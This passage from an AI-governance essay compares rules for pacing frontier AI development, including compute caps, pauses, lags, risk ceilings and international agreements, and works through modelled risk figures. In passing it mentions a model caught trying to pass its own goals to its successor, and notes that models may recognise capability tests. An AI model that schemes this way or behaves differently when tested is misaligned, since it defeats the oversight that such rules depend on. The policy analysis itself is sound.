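a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)),

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research and a is how productive that research is. If a is 1, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Returns diminish quickly. Moving all of the company's compute into safety research gives it 20 times as much compute but only 2.7 times as much learning.

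Nobody knows what a is, and the regulator has to choose a rule before finding out.

| Rule | What the company must do | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give customers and safety research at least a set share each | How the company classifies its compute, and whether it publishes its safety research |
| Pause, all compute to customers | Stop all research for a time | That no compute trains or improves models |
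| Pause with safety research | Move the capabilities share to safety research for a time | That capabilities research has stopped, and that the safety compute really does safety research |
| Lag | Use only older models for capabilities research | Which model the researchers use |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety research | How the company classifies its compute, and whether it publishes its safety research |
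| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly hazard below a set level, slowing down if necessary | The hazard itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The first five rules fix the dates and let the danger vary, while the ceiling does the reverse. Gan sets the ceiling so that it causes 12 months of delay if a is 1. The same ceiling causes 25 months of delay if a is 0.5 and 52 months if a is 0.25.

If safety research achieves nothing, some of the rules raise the chance of catastrophe. Compute floors that cause a year of delay raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because AI spends longer at dangerous levels. A lag that causes the same delay raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when each month is most dangerous. A year's pause at the very start still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the company hurries through the later levels.

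A monthly ceiling on hazard also limits total risk less than it seems to. Gan's ceiling is 4.9% a month for three companies together. If the hazard stayed at that level for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly worse than at full speed. Gan tested the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, adjusting each rule to cause the same maximum delay. Compute floors reduced the chance of catastrophe in all ten cases, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction. A regulator who cares about total risk could cap cumulative hazard instead, but assessors would find that no easier to measure.

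### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline

A government worried about a foreign rival will want to limit delay as well as danger. Under Gan's deadline, no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. Simple arithmetic determines whether one rule can guarantee both limits.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 ≈ 57.
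3. With all compute in safety research and a = 1, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs about 17.2 months.
4. Full speed takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.

If a is 1, there is time to spare. But the time needed is proportional to 1/a, so if a is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, the company can't keep both promises under any rule. At a = 0.5, the halvings would take 34 months even if the company did nothing else.

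The company also has to develop AI in those 30 months. Gan proposes using all compute for safety research for a year, with no increase in capability. The company's compute quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven eighths continues to go to safety research, and every level of capability arrives exactly a year later than it would have at full speed.

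This plan keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. At that value it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed benchmark. If a is 1, it leaves 2%. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months. They lose only 13% of the value of five years of services, but only because services become much more valuable later.

A real company could hardly follow this plan without outside funding. It would have no revenue from customers for two and a half years, while the scenario assumes that it keeps doubling its chips every six months. The result doesn't depend on this growth, since the plan still comes within 17% of the theoretical minimum productivity in a simpler version of the scenario with no growth. But even then, someone would have to pay for the chips and electricity.

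Better evidence about *a* would greatly reduce the services customers lose under the promises. If the regulator could be sure that *a* was at least 1, the company could learn for only 7.5 months, then give customers 39% of its compute during the replay. Customers would lose 4.1% of five years of services instead of 13%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

No such evidence exists. Gan chose the scale for a so that a = 1 reproduces a guess by Lifland and colleagues that capping assessed risk could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The plan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models still applies to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge no longer applies by the end, the plan needs a above 1. The minimum values of a would be the same if the full-speed risk were 10% instead of 75%, as long as the ceiling fell in proportion.

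In the scenario, a year's pause devoted to safety research works best at the start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. Waiting is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive *and* early knowledge fades. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month 9, but starting then beats starting at once by only 3 points. On the baseline assumptions, waiting until the last two months would be a mistake, because the current model is by then so dangerous that pausing there adds more risk than the research can remove.

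### Who gives up the compute

In a companion paper, Gan asks whether the compute for extra safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research, and compares the two options by the services that customers lose under each.

Taking compute from customers harms them immediately but causes no delay. Taking it from capabilities research makes them wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will no longer need when the scenario ends. The more compute customers stand to gain at that point, the more the delay harms them. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers does less harm if they would then get over 63.5% of all compute. Below that share, capabilities research should contribute too.

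Suppose customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Taking safety compute from those services, and using more of it early, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with a lower estimate. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. But a company that already spends most of its compute on research would give up less by taking safety compute from capabilities research. Gan cites one frontier company's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than paying customers.

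The company may disagree, because its rivals gain if it slows its research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates what three racing companies would do if a rule made each of them spend 25% of its compute on safety. They would raise capabilities research from 50% to 75% of their compute and leave none for serving customers, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. The calculation exaggerates this response because it assumes the companies earn nothing from customers. Still, the result is a good reason to pair a safety floor with a cap on capabilities research.

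### Caps and lags together

In November 2026, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project compared a cap on research compute with two other rules. One was a lag on the models that do research. The other was a freeze, which would bar any model above a fixed level of capability from AI research, however old it was. They judged caps about as good as lags and freezes or slightly better, but said they could well change their minds.

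Ignoring politics, they would combine the immediate effect of a cap with the later benefits of a lag or freeze. The following table shows the company's lasting speed, as a share of its normal speed, using a cap that cuts capabilities research from 64% of compute to 15% and a lag of nine months.

| Better AI doubles research speed every | Cap alone | Lag alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 48% | 81% | 43% |
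| 6 months | 48% | 56% | 34% |
| 3 months | 48% | 42% | 27% |

The figures assume, as in earlier examples, that research speed grows with the square root of compute. The speed r under both rules solves

r = 0.48 × 2^(−9r/D),

where D is the doubling time in months. The cap has the same effect however much AI contributes to research. The lag has little effect while AI contributes little, and overtakes the cap once AI is speeding up research very quickly. Together they slow the company less than one would get by multiplying their separate effects, which would give 27% in the middle row instead of 34%. This is because a capped company's newest model is not so far ahead of its old ones.

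Adding a lag to a cap should also be fairly easy to enforce, since both depend on the verified compute records that Lifland recommends. Once the records exist, enforcing the lag mainly requires the auditors to check which model did each research job.

If only one of the rules is politically possible, elifland and romeo would accept it, whichever it is. They therefore disagree less than it seems with the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers blocking internal deployment.

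### Which rule comes first

The AI Futures Project has changed its preferred order. In August, Lifland and colleagues wanted to start with the rule that takes the least preparation and move towards better but harder ones. The government would begin with a pause as a stopgap, then choose either compute floors or a lag, but not both, and finally move to a ceiling on assessed risk. The group's members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should start at once, though all supported a moderate trial.

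By November Lifland wanted companies to begin pacing as soon as possible. The first step was now verified disclosure of how companies use their compute. Dean and Larsen proposed then capping capabilities research and using the year this gained to set up something more lasting. Starting with disclosure seems sensible, because it commits nobody to a particular speed and every later step depends on it. But disclosure doesn't slow progress by itself, so a government that stopped there would achieve very little.

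Lifland and colleagues put the ceiling last because it needs competent outside assessors who don't yet exist, but they think it would be worth the effort. Unlike a compute cap, a ceiling gives a company a reason to use safer algorithms even if they are ten times less efficient. If staff caught a model trying to give its successor its own goals, a ceiling would push the company to withdraw that model, while a cap would only slow work on its replacement. But a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, which is much harder to do with a cap that applies equally to everyone.

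By Leicht's standard, which is broader than the risk of catastrophe, AI should go faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. A government using that standard might let companies speed up once hospitals and banks had repaired their software. Lifland, who thinks aligning superintelligence will take many years, would not let them. Two people could therefore agree on the first rule but disagree about when to relax it.

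Rules can also serve different purposes at the same time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* considers training compute one of the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models for closer scrutiny. A regulator could use training compute to determine which companies it covers, then cap their research compute to set their pace. It could tighten or loosen that cap based on capability tests, as Lifland and colleagues suggest. An error in any one measurement would do less harm than if the whole rule depended on it.

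A government may start with whatever it can do quickly. The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. It feared hacking, but it was also concerned, for reasons unrelated to safety, that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both the government and more customers. A limit that officials improvise for several reasons is hard to evaluate because nobody has said what it was supposed to achieve.

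### One company

A rule's effects depend heavily on whom it binds. In Gan's racing scenario, three companies would finish in 18 months if they competed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all of them, they would finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The slower pace would serve the companies' own joint interests, without counting anyone else's.

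For the three companies as a group, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. This is mostly because a month's head start improves its chance of dominating the market, and partly because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. So when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than under a common rule.

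The 18 months for racing companies is an assumption, because Gan chose the strength of competition to produce it, and the contrast with 69 months depends on it. But the direction of the result is plausible, and it applies to agreements that don't limit speed. In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, they would keep racing.

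In these calculations, how companies use a delay matters more than how long it lasts. If the common rule may cause no more than a year of delay, it lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 47%. The learn-then-replay plan also takes a year longer than full speed, but lowers it to 2% if a is 1. The common rule does worse because it keeps safety research at 5% of compute.

Alternatively, every company could publish its capabilities research immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace set by the common rule, but foreign rivals would read the same papers.

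### One country

A US rule could bind all American companies at once, but not Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown in the US alone to gain about a year at most.

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic. He argues that the important American advantage is its lead in compute, about nine to one, rather than its few months' lead in research. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had earlier estimated that the US had 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of between six and seven to one. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

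Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The square-root rule gives the same answer, since √3.5 ≈ 1.9. If the US used up some of its lead on safety and security, one of its companies could keep pace with its Chinese counterpart using less than a third of its own compute. The US could also run far more AI in its economy and armed forces than China. If China put half its compute into research and one American company matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much compute left over as China, or 15 times as much if three American companies each matched it.

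He considers three ways this could go wrong. The first is that China might pool its compute when the US can't. This seems serious, because American compute is spread across several competing companies. If China gave one developer three times as much compute, the American company's compute advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only 8% faster than the Chinese developer's.

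Export controls on chips might also fail, and a long slowdown gives smugglers and Chinese chipmakers more time to close the gap. Finally, the US might lose its lead by accident, because a government can loosen a cap overnight but might learn too late that it needs to. Parrack's argument therefore works best for a moderate slowdown with good intelligence about Chinese progress.

The effect of an American slowdown also depends on how China advances. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a leader. If the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, about 81% of its current progress must come from the leader's ideas and models. That share is inferred from guesses about the lead, not measured. If it is roughly right, better security at American companies would slow China more than most people assume and make an American slowdown safer.

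If the follower keeps racing, a risk ceiling or a lag can lower the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the danger worldwide. Both rules cause most of their delay late, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability and run systems as dangerous as the leader's with weaker safeguards. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly and did not have this effect in Gan's scenario. This result is a problem for the argument that lags are better because they slow AI most when it is most dangerous.

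### All leading countries

An agreement between countries could last much longer, and Lifland and colleagues think it might gain years or even decades. Lifland favours an early pause, but if China would not agree to any terms, he would want the US to end the pause and resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

Gan examines what could hold such an agreement together. Each country gains from a joint pause but would gain more by secretly continuing while the other waits. Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive without costing more than the pause is worth. In Gan's example, the necessary rate of detection is

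m = 0.383 / w

discoveries a month, where w is the number of months in which the other country can still respond. At the start w is 12, so m is 0.032, which gives a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter, because a country that gets caught loses everything it gained. But 68% of attempts would still succeed, so a government that couldn't tolerate one successful cheat would have to pay for far more monitoring.

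The pause also becomes harder to enforce over time. Both countries keep adding chips, so a country that cheats later could reach the frozen frontier faster. In the example, the follower would need 12 months to reach it if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The countries lack the resources to deter cheating once this time, w, falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

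| Change to the agreement | Months for which it can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 0 |

The AI Futures Project's own proposed agreement includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these. Gan invented the values that the countries place on winning and surviving, so the months are only illustrative. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats overtakes the paused leader but doesn't finish first.

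Growth in compute limits how long an agreement can last, so one that also limited new chips should last longer. Governments can also prepare ways to monitor compute more cheaply. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, and that intelligence agencies find ways to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation.

How much safety a joint pause brings depends heavily on what happens when it ends, so an agreement that doesn't also plan the restart could achieve almost nothing. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A two-year joint pause with continued safety research reduces it to 7% if the first country to finish makes everyone safe, for instance by using its AI to protect the world. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country also finishes, the chance is still 79%.

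### The variables compared

The table covers the main candidates, plus assessed risk, which is the quantity that a ceiling limits. A high gameability rating counts against a variable. The ratings are rough judgements, made on the assumption that a government can compel access to a company's records.

| Control variable | Measurability | Gameability | Safety relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of a training run | High: inspectors can check operations against hardware | High over time: better algorithms and data, longer reasoning | Moderate: covers dangers nobody has listed, but tracks capability less closely each year |
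| Compute for capabilities research | Moderate: good enough to enforce a large cut, not a precise limit | Moderate: mislabelled projects, outside chips, more efficient AI researchers | Moderate to high: slows self-improvement, but the use of the freed chips matters |
| Release date | Very high: anyone can see it | Very high: the company keeps using the model itself | Low, except against misuse by customers |
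| Waiting period before research use | High for dates, moderate for the purpose of each use | Moderate: disputes over what counts as a new model | Moderate, and higher as AI does more of the research |
| Capability threshold | Low to moderate: models may recognise tests | Moderate to high: weak tests, definitions that companies rewrite | High for listed dangers, low for others |
| Speed of measured capability gains | Low to moderate: can detect a doubling of speed, not a small change | Low if tests are honest, high if companies can hide ability | Moderate: slows harmless and dangerous progress alike |
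| Breadth of deployment | High for customers, low for permissions and internal use | High: spare chips can go to research | High for misuse, low for a company's own agents unless the rule counts them |
| Assessed monthly risk | Very low: rests on assessors' judgement | Unknown: companies will press assessors for low estimates | Highest in principle, though many months at the ceiling can add up to a large risk |
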